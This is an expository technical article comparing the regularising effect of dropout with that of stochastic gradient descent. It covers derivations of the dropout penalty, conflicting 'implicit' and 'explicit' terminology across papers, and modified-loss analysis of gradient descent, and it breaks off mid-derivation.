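# How dropout's regularisation differs from that of stochastic gradient descent, and what the difference does for generalisation

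## Dropout, stochastic gradient descent and the two meanings of "implicit"

Dropout switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at every training step. After training, the network uses all its units. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, where a large network learns a small training set almost perfectly but does badly on other examples. Practitioners have kept using it since. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, cite several large language and image models trained with dropout.

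Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, is itself random because each step uses only a small random sample of the data. Dropout adds more noise, but unlike SGD, it also changes the loss that training minimises on average.

### A network, a loss and a training step

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units. For an input $x$, unit $r$ contributes $a_r\sigma(w_r^\top x)$ to the output, where $w_r$ holds the unit's input weights, $a_r$ is its output weight and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The prediction is the sum of these contributions:

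$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. In deeper networks, each unit of the last hidden layer also adds one term to the output, so much of the theory applies to them if dropout acts only on that layer.

The training set has $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$. The training loss is half the mean squared error with every unit present:

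$$R_S(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

If $R_S(\theta)=0$, the network fits every training example exactly, and $\theta$ is an interpolating solution. Large networks usually have many such solutions, which can behave very differently on new data.

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) lowers the loss by repeating one step,

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\varepsilon\,\nabla R_S(\theta_k).$$

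The gradient $\nabla R_S$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\varepsilon$ scales the length of the step. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path called the gradient flow of $R_S$.

SGD replaces the full gradient in the GD step with the gradient on a minibatch, a random subset of the data that typically contains 32 to 512 examples. Minibatch noise is the difference between this gradient and the full one. Every example is equally likely to be selected, so the noise averages to zero, and the average SGD step from any given point equals the GD step.

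### What dropout does to the loss

Dropout multiplies each unit's contribution by a random factor $\delta_r$, which equals $1/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise:

$$f_\theta(x;\delta)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\delta_r\,a_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x).$$

The number $p$ is the keep probability, $q=1-p$ is the drop rate, and the list of factors $\delta$ is the mask. Because survivors grow by $1/p$, each factor averages 1, and the prediction averaged over masks equals the prediction of the full network. (The 2012 version left survivors alone during training, with $p=1/2$, and halved the units' outgoing weights at test time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, the longer paper that followed, note that the two versions are equivalent once one rescales the learning rate and the initial weights.)

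Dropout leaves the average prediction unchanged but changes the average loss. Suppose there is a single training example with target 3, and two units that contribute 1 and 2. The full network predicts 3, so $R_S=0$. With $p=1/2$, the masked prediction is 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability. These predictions average to 3 because their errors cancel, but half the squared error is 4.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5, which averages to 2.5. If the two units instead contribute 1.5 each, the full network still predicts 3, but the average loss under dropout falls to 2.25. Dropout training therefore favours the second interpolating solution over the first, whereas plain GD on $R_S$ stays at whichever one it reaches.

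Write $R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)$ for the loss under mask $\delta$. Its average over all masks is the average dropout loss $L$, and the dropout penalty $R_1$ is the excess of $L$ over the training loss:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\,R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta),\qquad R_1(\theta)=L(\theta)-R_S(\theta).$$

For squared loss with dropout on the last hidden layer, $R_1$ is $(1-p)/(2p)$ times the sum of the squared unit contributions, averaged over the examples. The gradient that a dropout step follows then splits into three parts, a decomposition that Chizat and colleagues also use:

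$$\nabla R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)=\nabla R_S(\theta)+\nabla R_1(\theta)+\text{mask noise}.$$

Mask noise is the difference between a single dropout gradient and the gradient of $L$. Like minibatch noise, it averages to zero. The middle term does not average to zero, and SGD has no equivalent term.

Srivastava and colleagues draw a fresh mask for every example in a minibatch. Theoretical work often applies one mask per step to all the examples, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) do in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*. Both choices give the same $L$ and the same penalty, but the mask noise is usually weaker with separate masks because their fluctuations partly average out across the minibatch.

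### What its inventors wanted from it

Hinton and colleagues gave two reasons why dropping units should help. The first is that it discourages co-adaptation, in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with several particular other units. Such combinations may work only on the training examples. When any other unit may be dropped, each unit has to learn something useful in many settings. The second reason is model averaging. A network with $m$ hidden units contains $2^m$ smaller networks, one for each choice of which units to keep, and dropout trains a random sample of them with shared weights. At test time, the full network approximates their combined prediction using the computation of a single network.

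Dropout produced large early gains on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best published result for a standard feedforward network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout cut this to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the input pixels cut it to about 110. These runs also capped the length of each unit's input weight vector and began with a very high learning rate, so dropout was not the only change.

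Chizat and colleagues regard both of the original intuitions as still hypothetical, and later theory has mostly taken a different approach, which starts from ideas already in the 2014 paper. Srivastava and colleagues observe there that dropout minimises an expected loss, and for linear regression they average over the masks analytically and obtain a penalty on the squared weights. They also attribute dropout's slow training (two to three times slower than an ordinary network) to very noisy updates, and add that this randomness probably prevents overfitting. They therefore had both the penalty and the noise as possible explanations, but did not try to determine how much each contributes.

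Early dropout networks were trained with SGD (Hinton and colleagues used minibatches of 100), and combining the two is still normal practice. "Dropout versus SGD" therefore has to mean SGD with dropout against SGD without it. Both runs have minibatch noise, and the dropout run adds the penalty and the mask noise. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) keeps the minibatch size fixed throughout its experiments to exclude any effect of minibatch noise from the comparison. Combining dropout with full-batch GD removes minibatch noise altogether, but is practical only on small data sets.

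### Generalisation and flat solutions

A network generalises if it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. Researchers estimate this with a test set held back from training. Regularisation is anything in the training procedure that improves generalisation by influencing which solution training reaches, whether or not it also worsens the fit to the training data.

Much of the work on both dropout and SGD studies generalisation through flatness. A solution is flat if the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. One reason to expect flat solutions to generalise, which *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces to Hinton and Zemel and to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, is that their weights can be written down with only a few digits each, so the whole model has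 a short description and is in that sense simple. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reviews another reason, which applies to classifiers. If small changes to the weights don't change how nearby points are classified, the boundary between classes must lie at some distance from the data.

The link to noise comes largely from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They found that SGD settles in flat solutions when minibatches are small and in sharp solutions that generalise worse when they are large, and they attributed the difference to the noise in the small-batch gradient. This raised the question of whether dropout's noise works the same way. However, Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argues against treating flatness as a universal proxy for generalisation.

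### The same penalty under two names

Some authors call $R_1$ implicit regularisation and others call it explicit. They mean the same quantity.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied networks without the non-linear function $\sigma$ and found that dropout pushes all hidden units towards equal influence, much as in the example with contributions of 1.5 each. They derived the penalty and described it as "an explicit instantiation of the implicit bias of dropout". Arora and Mianjy later changed their terminology. In *Dropout*, Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), including Mianjy, call the penalty an explicit regulariser and contrast it with the implicit effect of gradient descent.

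Wei and colleagues make the sharpest distinction between explicit and implicit regularisation. They define the explicit regulariser as $R_1$, the difference between the average loss under dropout and the ordinary loss. They use "implicit" only for effects of the training algorithm that leave the objective unchanged, such as those of mask noise. They note in a footnote that Mianjy and colleagues had used the word in the opposite sense.

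Zhang and Xu (2022) use the older sense of "implicit" in their title, *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*. They call $R_1$ implicit because it is not written into the loss but results from training on squared error with random masks. In one experiment they add a term to the loss by hand, and they call that explicit regularisation. In the related-work section of the journal version, Zhang and Xu (2024) acknowledge that $R_1$ resembles the gap that Mianjy and colleagues and Wei and colleagues had studied. In their paper with Li and Luo on dropout's dynamics, however, they call the penalty an "explicit regularization effect".

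Both camps apply a reasonable test. $R_1$ is implicit if the test is whether someone put the term into the loss on purpose, and explicit if the test is whether the term belongs to the loss that training minimises on average. The regularising effect of SGD is implicit on either test. Recent papers still use the words differently. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, call early stopping, minibatching and dropout all implicit, and look for the penalty that would reproduce each one's effect. Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, apply the words to implementations, so dropout is implicit when it uses random masks and explicit when it is written into the loss as a penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the textbook distinction between a penalty that changes the objective and step sizes or stopping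 times that change the path through the weights, which comes closest to the distinction made by Wei and colleagues.

A reader who applies Wei and colleagues' vocabulary to Zhang and Xu's title will mistake a claim about the penalty for one about noise, and come away with nearly the reverse of what Zhang and Xu argue. Outside quotations, it is safer to drop both adjectives and write "dropout penalty", "mask noise" or "minibatch noise".

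Because its steps have finite length, SGD follows the gradient flow of a slightly different loss, called the modified loss, more closely than that of the loss it descends. The part of the modified loss proportional to the learning rate $\varepsilon$ is called the learning-rate correction.

The notation is as inconsistent as the terminology, so a formula copied from one paper into another can easily end up with the keep and drop probabilities swapped.

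| Work | Its symbol for the keep probability | Its name for $R_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mianjy and colleagues | $\theta$ | implicit bias, in explicit form |
| Arora and colleagues | $1-p$ | explicit regulariser |
| Wei and colleagues | $1-q$ | explicit regulariser |
| Zhang and Xu | $p$ | implicit regularisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | $p$ | explicit regularisation effect |
| Chizat and colleagues | $q$ | dropout penalty |

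Wei and colleagues also print the noise for the units that dropout keeps as $q/(q-1)$, which is negative. The noise has the zero mean they claim only if this value is $q/(1-q)$.

### The claim

Zhang and Xu claim that dropout differs in kind from SGD, because dropout's penalty $R_1$ keeps its full strength as the learning rate goes to zero, while SGD's learning-rate correction vanishes. They also claim that this penalty contributes more to dropout's flatter solutions and better test accuracy than the part of its modified loss that depends on the learning rate.

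## Deriving the penalty that dropout adds to the average loss

Zhang and Xu's comparison of dropout with SGD depends on the penalty $R_1$ containing no learning rate. For squared error with dropout on the last hidden layer, a short calculation gives $R_1$ exactly for a network of any depth. Other losses and other placements of dropout need an approximation.

### The calculation

Let $c_{ir}=a_r\sigma(w_r^\top x_i)$ be the contribution of unit $r$ to the prediction on example $i$. In a deeper network, $c_{ir}$ is the activation of unit $r$ in the last hidden layer times its output weight. Write the random factor on each unit as $\delta_r=1+\eta_r$, so that $\eta_r$ equals $(1-p)/p$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ with probability $1-p$. Its mean and variance are

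$$\mathbb{E}\,\eta_r=p\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}-(1-p)=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\eta_r^2=p\cdot\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2}+(1-p)=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The masked prediction is then the full prediction plus noise that averages to zero:

$$f_\theta(x_i;\delta)=f_\theta(x_i)+\sum_{r}\eta_r c_{ir}.$$

Let $e_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ be the error of the full network. The squared error under the mask is

$$\Bigl(e_i+\sum_r\eta_r c_{ir}\Bigr)^2=e_i^2+2e_i\sum_r\eta_r c_{ir}+\sum_r\eta_r^2c_{ir}^2+\sum_{r\neq s}\eta_r\eta_s\,c_{ir}c_{is}.$$

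Now average over masks. The term $e_i^2$ contains no noise and stays as it is. The term in $2e_i$ vanishes because each $\eta_r$ has mean zero. The products $\eta_r\eta_s$ vanish as well, because the units drop independently and the average of the product is therefore the product of two zero averages. In the remaining sum, each $\eta_r^2$ averages to $(1-p)/p$. Averaging over the examples and including the factor $\tfrac12$ from the loss gives

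$$L(\theta)=R_S(\theta)+R_1(\theta),\qquad R_1(\theta)=\frac{1-p}{2np}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{m}c_{ir}^2.$$

The learning rate $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in $R_1$ because the calculation holds the weights fixed and averages only over masks. The targets $y_i$ don't appear either, so $R_1$ can be computed on unlabelled inputs. The factor $(1-p)/p$ sets the penalty's strength. It is 0 without dropout, about 0.11 at $p=0.9$, and 1 at $p=0.5$.

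### Which assumptions matter

The formula is exact for squared error because a square has no third-order terms, so only the mean and variance of the mask affect the average loss. Gaussian factors with mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$ would therefore produce the same penalty as dropout.

Noise from dropout on the last hidden layer enters the prediction linearly. Noise in an earlier layer passes through $\sigma$ first, and the average output of a non-linear function generally differs from its output at the average input. The masked prediction then does not average to the full prediction, and the term containing $e_i$ does not average to zero.

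Independence between units removes the cross terms. If a single coin toss decided whether two units were both kept or both dropped, the penalty on one example would be $\frac{1-p}{2p}(c_1+c_2)^2$, which is the same for every way of dividing a given prediction between them. The penalty differs between these solutions only because dropout drops units independently. The derivation does not need independence between examples, because $L$ is an average over examples.

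Zhang and Xu assume a single output for convenience. With several outputs, $c_{ir}$ becomes a vector and its squared length replaces $c_{ir}^2$. An output bias adds nothing to $R_1$ if dropout doesn't act on it. The proof doesn't require a wide network or an exact fit to the data.

### Three networks that fit the same point

With two hidden units and $p=0.5$, dropout either doubles or removes each unit's contribution. For a single input with target 1, contributions of $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(3,-2)$ all sum to 1, so $R_S=0$ for each. The table lists the prediction under each of the four equally likely masks, with half the squared error in brackets.

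| Contributions | Both dropped | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Both kept | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$ | 0 (0.5) | 2 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) | 2 (0.5) | 0.5 |
| $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0 (0.5) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (0.5) | 0.25 |
| $(3,\,-2)$ | 0 (0.5) | 6 (12.5) | −4 (12.5) | 2 (0.5) | 6.5 |

The formula gives the same numbers. With $n=1$ and $p=0.5$, its prefactor is $\tfrac12$, and halving each sum of squared contributions gives $0.5$, $0.25$ and $6.5$.

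The even split has the smallest penalty, and the pair that cancels has a penalty 26 times as large. For any number of units,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m}c_r^2=\frac{f^2}{m}+\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Bigl(c_r-\frac{f}{m}\Bigr)^2,\qquad f=\sum_{r=1}^m c_r.$$

The first term depends only on the prediction and the width. The second measures how unequal the contributions are. It is zero when they are all equal and grows rapidly when large positive and negative contributions offset each other.

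The first term also means that dropout moves the network away from an exact fit. In the example with an even split, the average loss for a total prediction $s$ is $\tfrac12(s-1)^2+\tfrac14s^2$. This is smallest at $s=2/3$, where it equals $1/6$, compared with $0.25$ at the exact fit $s=1$. Dropout therefore both selects among interpolating solutions and shrinks predictions towards zero. For $m$ units, the loss is smallest at $s=1/(1+\frac{1-p}{pm})$, so the shrinkage weakens as the network gets wider.

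An even split on many training examples at once requires the units to respond alike on all of them. This links the penalty to condensation, the grouping of units' input weights into a few directions.

### Other losses and deeper networks

For other losses and for dropout in earlier layers, Wei and colleagues approximate the penalty with a second-order Taylor expansion. Let $h$ be the vector of activations in one hidden layer for an input $x$, and let $F$ be the function that the later layers apply to $h$. Dropout on this layer changes $h_r$ to $h_r+\eta_rh_r$. To second order, the loss $\ell$ changes by

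$$\ell\bigl(F(h+\eta\odot h)\bigr)-\ell\bigl(F(h)\bigr)\approx\sum_r g_r\,\eta_rh_r+\frac12\sum_{r,s}B_{rs}\,\eta_rh_r\,\eta_sh_s,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, and $B$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Averaging over masks works as before. The linear term vanishes, only the diagonal of $B$ survives, and the result is $\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_rB_{rr}h_r^2$.

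The chain rule splits $B$ into two parts:

$$B=J^\top H_{\mathrm{out}}J+M.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to $h$. $H_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the Hessian of the loss at the output, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the outputs. $M$ collects the second derivatives of the later layers themselves, each weighted by the gradient of the loss at the output. Wei and colleagues discard $M$, which leaves

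$$R_1(x)\approx\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_rh_r^2\,\bigl[J^\top H_{\mathrm{out}}J\bigr]_{rr}.$$

If dropout acts on several layers, the penalty is the sum of this expression over those layers. The masks of different layers are independent, so the cross terms between layers average to zero at second order.

For squared error with dropout on the last hidden layer, the approximation reduces to the exact formula already derived. In this case $H_{\mathrm{out}}=1$, $J$ consists of the output weights $a_r$, and $M=0$ because the output is linear in $h$, so the expression becomes $\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_ra_r^2h_r^2$.

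For classification with cross-entropy loss, let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. The diagonal entries of $H_{\mathrm{out}}$ are $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, which are largest at $\pi_k=0.5$ and close to zero when $\pi_k$ is near 0 or 1. The penalty therefore falls mainly on unstable predictions for classes with intermediate probabilities. A plain penalty on squared weights does not depend on the data.

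The penalty printed in Wei and colleagues' paper has a sign error. Their misprinted noise value, which would give the noise a mean of $-2q$ instead of zero, carries over into the penalty's prefactor, printed as $\frac{q}{2(q-1)}$ with $q=1-p$. At $q=0.5$ this equals $-\tfrac12$, so the term would reward instability instead of penalising it. The correct prefactor is $\frac{q}{2(1-q)}$, which is $\frac{1-p}{2p}$. The final version of their formula omits the prefactor for simplicity, so it has to be put back.

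The approximation leaves out $M$, which Wei and colleagues discard because it can make the penalty negative and because earlier work had found it less important. $M$ vanishes wherever the loss gradient at the output is zero, as with squared error on an example that the network fits exactly, but it need not be small early in training. In networks whose later layers use only ReLU units (which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$), $M$ is zero almost everywhere. However, the approximation also leaves out the effect of a mask pushing a unit across the corner at $z=0$, which a Taylor expansion cannot capture.

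The derivation also omits every term beyond second order. A Taylor expansion works for small changes, but at $p=0.5$ dropout changes each activation by its full size. Wei and colleagues argue that the next layer adds up many activations, so the noise partly averages out. If 1,000 units, each with activation 1, feed a unit in the next layer through weights of 1, the sum is 1,000 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 32, or 3%. The argument fails when contributions cancel, as in the $(3,-2)$ network, where the sum is 1 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 3.6.

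They also checked the approximation on an LSTM, a recurrent network for text, with a drop rate of 0.5 on the hidden layers. Dropout raised the average training loss by 0.053, and the formula underestimated this increase by 0.009, or 17%. That is reasonably close, but errors of opposite sign on different examples can cancel in an average over the training set. Training also follows the gradient of the penalty, which the formula may approximate poorly even when it gives an accurate value.

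Agrawal and colleagues have since designed a version of the penalty for Transformers, starting from the formula for two-layer networks.

### Linear and logistic regression

Several special cases of the penalty were known before the general formula. In linear regression, dropout removes input features instead of hidden units. The prediction is $\sum_j\beta_jx_{ij}$, so feature $j$ plays the part of a unit with contribution $\beta_jx_{ij}$, and the penalty is

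$$R_1=\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_j\beta_j^2\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i}x_{ij}^2.$$

This is ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, except that each weight's penalty is scaled by the mean square of its feature. If all features have the same mean square, the two methods are the same.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the idea to generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. For the whole family, the exact penalty doesn't depend on the labels. They used this to estimate it from unlabelled documents as well as labelled ones, which improved text classification. For logistic regression, their second-order approximation, divided by $n$ to match the notation here, is

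$$R_1\approx\frac{1-p}{2pn}\sum_{i}\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\sum_jx_{ij}^2\beta_j^2,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ has label 1. (Their separate formula for the variance of the noise contains a stray $\tfrac12$, which doesn't carry over into the penalty.) The approximation is too high for predictions near 0.5 and too low for very confident ones. In a test on newsgroup posts, it followed the exact penalty for most of training and deteriorated only as the model became very confident.

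A large weight on a feature adds nothing to the dropout penalty on examples where the feature is zero, and little where the prediction is confident. Dropout should therefore suit rare but informative features, such as unusual words in a document. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. They trained on 75 examples and averaged over 100 runs. On test examples where an informative feature was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and tuned ridge regression 66%. Over the whole test set the gap was smaller, with dropout at 55% and ridge regression at 53%.

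Wager and colleagues add that a rare feature incurs a low penalty only if it combines with other features to produce a confident prediction whenever it is active. In this model, dropout therefore favours a form of co-adaptation, which Hinton and colleagues had wanted dropout to prevent.

The ridge result doesn't carry over to deep networks. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a plain ridge penalty to networks trained with dropout, then trained networks with that penalty instead of dropout. Median test accuracy was 97.85% with the penalty, 97.86% without any penalty and 98.35% with dropout.

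### Matrix factorisation and linear networks

Matrix factorisation approximates a matrix $X$ by a product $UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $d$ columns each. Each pair of columns $u_k,v_k$ acts like a hidden unit, and dropout removes pairs at random. Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, proved that the average squared error under dropout is exactly

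$$\|X-UV^\top\|_F^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\|u_k\|^2\|v_k\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is the earlier calculation with every entry of $X$ as a training example. Pair $k$ contributes $U_{ik}V_{jk}$ to entry $(i,j)$, and the squares of these contributions add up to $\|u_k\|^2\|v_k\|^2$. The factor $\tfrac12$ is missing because their loss doesn't include it.

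They then found that, at a fixed keep probability, this penalty favours factorisations with more columns. Duplicating every column of $U$ and $V$ and dividing all entries by $\sqrt2$ leaves the product $UV^\top$ unchanged but halves the penalty, and repeating the step drives the penalty towards zero. The equivalent step in a neural network replaces each unit with two copies that each contribute half as much.

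To stop this, Cavazza and colleagues let the keep probability fall with the width. If $p_1$ is the keep probability at width one, they set

$$p(d)=\frac{p_1}{d-(d-1)p_1},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\frac{1-p(d)}{p(d)}=d\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{p_1}.$$

The strength of the penalty now grows in proportion to the width, and duplicating columns no longer helps. The keep probability $p$ falls sharply, from $p_1=0.9$ to 0.47 at width 10 and 0.05 at width 160.

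With this rule, the best factorisation also solves a simpler problem, in which the penalty is $\frac{1-p_1}{p_1}$ times the square of the nuclear norm of $UV^\top$. The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, is a standard stand-in for its rank. The solution subtracts the same amount from each singular value of $X$ and sets those that would become negative to zero, which lowers the rank. On a synthetic $100\times100$ matrix of rank 10 with added noise, dropout at a fixed $p=0.9$ had little effect on the rank, while the width-dependent rule recovered the rank of the noise-free matrix.

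Chizat and colleagues find the same scaling for very wide two-layer networks. They find that the penalty remains in two limits. In one of them, the keep probability shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, and the learning rate shrinks even faster. They consider such learning rates impractical for large networks. At an ordinary fixed keep probability, widening a network weakens the penalty for the same function.

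Mianjy and colleagues extended the matrix result to linear networks with one hidden layer. They assumed isotropic inputs ($\mathbb{E}\,xx^\top=I$), meaning that the features are uncorrelated and equally large on average. The penalty then has the same form as for matrices, with $u_k$ and $v_k$ as the outgoing and incoming weights of unit $k$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the penalty, so dropout penalises the product of their sizes rather than either size alone.

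Mianjy and colleagues also showed that every such network has an equivalent whose hidden units all have equal influence. For a network of width $m$ that computes $UV^\top x$, the smallest possible penalty is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\,\|UV^\top\|_*^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. Here the squared nuclear norm is the exact minimum at a fixed width, and the factor $1/m$ is the same dilution that Cavazza and colleagues had to counteract. The proof rotates the hidden layer without changing the function it computes, which is not generally possible once a non-linear function acts on each unit.

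The assumption about the inputs is also strong. Arora and colleagues show that without it, the penalty in a two-layer linear network amounts to a rescaling of the parameters and gives no useful control over complexity. They obtain a better result for matrix completion, where the training data include only some entries of a matrix. In that setting, the smallest penalty for a given matrix is a squared nuclear norm that gives more weight to rows and columns sampled more often. This norm was already known to support guarantees about the unseen entries.

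### Generalisation bounds for ReLU networks

A formula for the penalty doesn't by itself show that a low penalty leads to good predictions on new data. Arora and colleagues prove such a link for two-layer ReLU networks. Let $s_r$ be the root mean square of the activation of unit $r$ over the data distribution, and suppose that

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m}|a_r|\,s_r\le\alpha.$$

The dropout penalty controls $\alpha$. When computed over the whole data distribution, $R_1$ is $\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_ra_r^2s_r^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

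$$\Bigl(\sum_r|a_r|s_r\Bigr)^2\le m\sum_ra_r^2s_r^2=\frac{2pm}{1-p}\,R_1.$$

The two sides are equal when all units contribute equally, which the penalty favours. Arora and colleagues regard this as a precise sense in which dropout breaks up co-adaptation.

They then bound the Rademacher complexity of all networks with a given $\alpha$, which measures how well the best network in the set can match random labels. The bound needs an assumption about the inputs: for some $\beta$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ and every weight vector $v$,

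$$\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(v^\top x)^2\ge\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,(v^\top x)^2.$$

The condition is that no ReLU unit may erase almost all of its input signal. The complexity is then at most $2\alpha\sqrt{d/(\beta n)}$, where $d$ is the number of independent directions in the inputs. A lower bound shows that, for networks with a given penalty, this upper bound is tight up to a factor of $1/\sqrt\beta$.

Earlier bounds for dropout also required the weights to be small. Arora and colleagues don't need this assumption, and they show that dropout doesn't guarantee small weights. For any number, there is a data distribution and a network whose weights exceed that number while its penalty stays below 1. This is possible because a huge weight can add almost nothing to the penalty if the data barely activate it.

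The assumption about $\beta$ fails for raw images because pixel values are never negative, so a unit whose weights are all $-1$ outputs zero on every image. Arora and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of randomly chosen training inputs, and prove a second bound that doesn't involve $\beta$ but has larger constants. They report that their complexity measure predicts the observed gap between training and test error, but their bound on that gap is very loose. With 784 input dimensions and 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set, the complexity term in the second bound is about 5 at $\alpha=1$, while the squared error can't exceed 4 because they limit predictions and targets to between $-1$ and $1$. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a lower penalty leads to a smaller gap, but can't account for the size of dropout's gains on such data.

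## Deriving what gradient descent and SGD add at a finite learning rate

GD and SGD have no counterpart to the dropout penalty $R_1$, so any regularisation they provide must come from elsewhere. One possible source is the finite size of their steps. Backward error analysis, a method from the numerical solution of differential equations, gives a formula for a modified loss that describes the effect of finite steps.

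### Gradient descent

Suppose the modified loss is $R_S+\varepsilon Q$, with $Q$ still unknown. Start at $\theta$ and follow its gradient flow for a time $\varepsilon$, which corresponds to one GD step. To first order, the weights move by $-\varepsilon\nabla R_S$, exactly as in GD. The gradient also changes along the way, at a rate that depends on the Hessian $H$ of $R_S$, and this adds a second-order term:

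$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\theta-\varepsilon\nabla R_S+\varepsilon^2\Bigl(\tfrac12H\nabla R_S-\nabla Q\Bigr)+O(\varepsilon^3).$$

The GD step has no second-order term, so the bracket must be zero and $\nabla Q=\tfrac12H\nabla R_S$. Since $\nabla\|\nabla R_S\|^2=2H\nabla R_S$, the answer is $Q=\tfrac14\|\nabla R_S\|^2$, and the modified loss of GD is

$$R_S(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\|\nabla R_S(\theta)\|^2.$$

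Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied this argument to neural networks. After one step, GD differs from the flow of the modified loss by order $\varepsilon^3$, and from the flow of $R_S$ by order $\varepsilon^2$.

For the loss $C(x)=x^2/2$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, one GD step multiplies $x$ by 0.9, while the plain gradient flow over time $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.9048$. The modified loss is $0.525x^2$, and its flow over the same time multiplies $x$ by $e^{-0.105}\approx0.9003$. After ten steps, the factors are 0.349 for GD, 0.368 for the plain flow and 0.350 for the modified flow.

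In this example the correction only makes $x$ shrink faster. When a loss has many solutions, it can also change which one training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that has two weights and predicts $abx$ for a single training point $(x,y)$. Every pair with $ab=y/x$ fits the point exactly. The modified loss is

$$R_S\cdot\Bigl(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(a^2+b^2)x^2\Bigr),$$

so larger learning rates push the path towards solutions with smaller weights, which is also what they saw when they ran GD.

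The correction contains the factor $R_S$, so it is zero at every solution. More generally, the gradient of $R_S$ is zero at any minimum of $R_S$, so the correction is zero there too, and every local minimum of $R_S$ is also a local minimum of the modified loss. The correction can therefore change the path to a solution, but it can't move the weights once they reach one, whereas the dropout penalty still acts there.

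### SGD that visits every batch once per epoch

In practice, SGD usually shuffles the data for each epoch (one pass through the training set), divides them into $K=n/B$ batches of size $B$, and takes one step on each. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to this procedure.

Let $C_j$ be the loss on batch $j$ and $H_j$ its Hessian, so that $R_S$ is the average of the $C_j$. Number the batches in the order of their use and expand all $K$ steps around the starting point $\theta_0$:

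$$\theta_K=\theta_0-\varepsilon\sum_{j}\nabla C_j+\varepsilon^2\sum_{j}\sum_{i<j}H_j\nabla C_i+O(K^3\varepsilon^3).$$

The second-order term appears because each batch takes its gradient at a point that the earlier batches have already shifted. The first sum is $K\nabla R_S$ in any order, so minibatch noise cancels to first order over an epoch. The double sum does depend on the order. Averaged over all orders, batch $i$ comes before batch $j$ half the time, which gives

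$$\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}H_j\nabla C_i=\frac{K^2}{2}H\nabla R_S-\frac14\nabla\sum_j\|\nabla C_j\|^2.$$

The gradient flow of $R_S$, run for a time $K\varepsilon$, already produces the term with $K^2$. The learning-rate correction has to supply the rest, so the modified loss of SGD is

$$R_S+\frac{\varepsilon}{4K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|\nabla C_j\|^2.$$

The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of their mean plus their average squared distance from it. The modified loss therefore splits into

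$$R_S+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla R_S\|^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{4K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|\nabla C_j-\nabla R_S\|^2.$$

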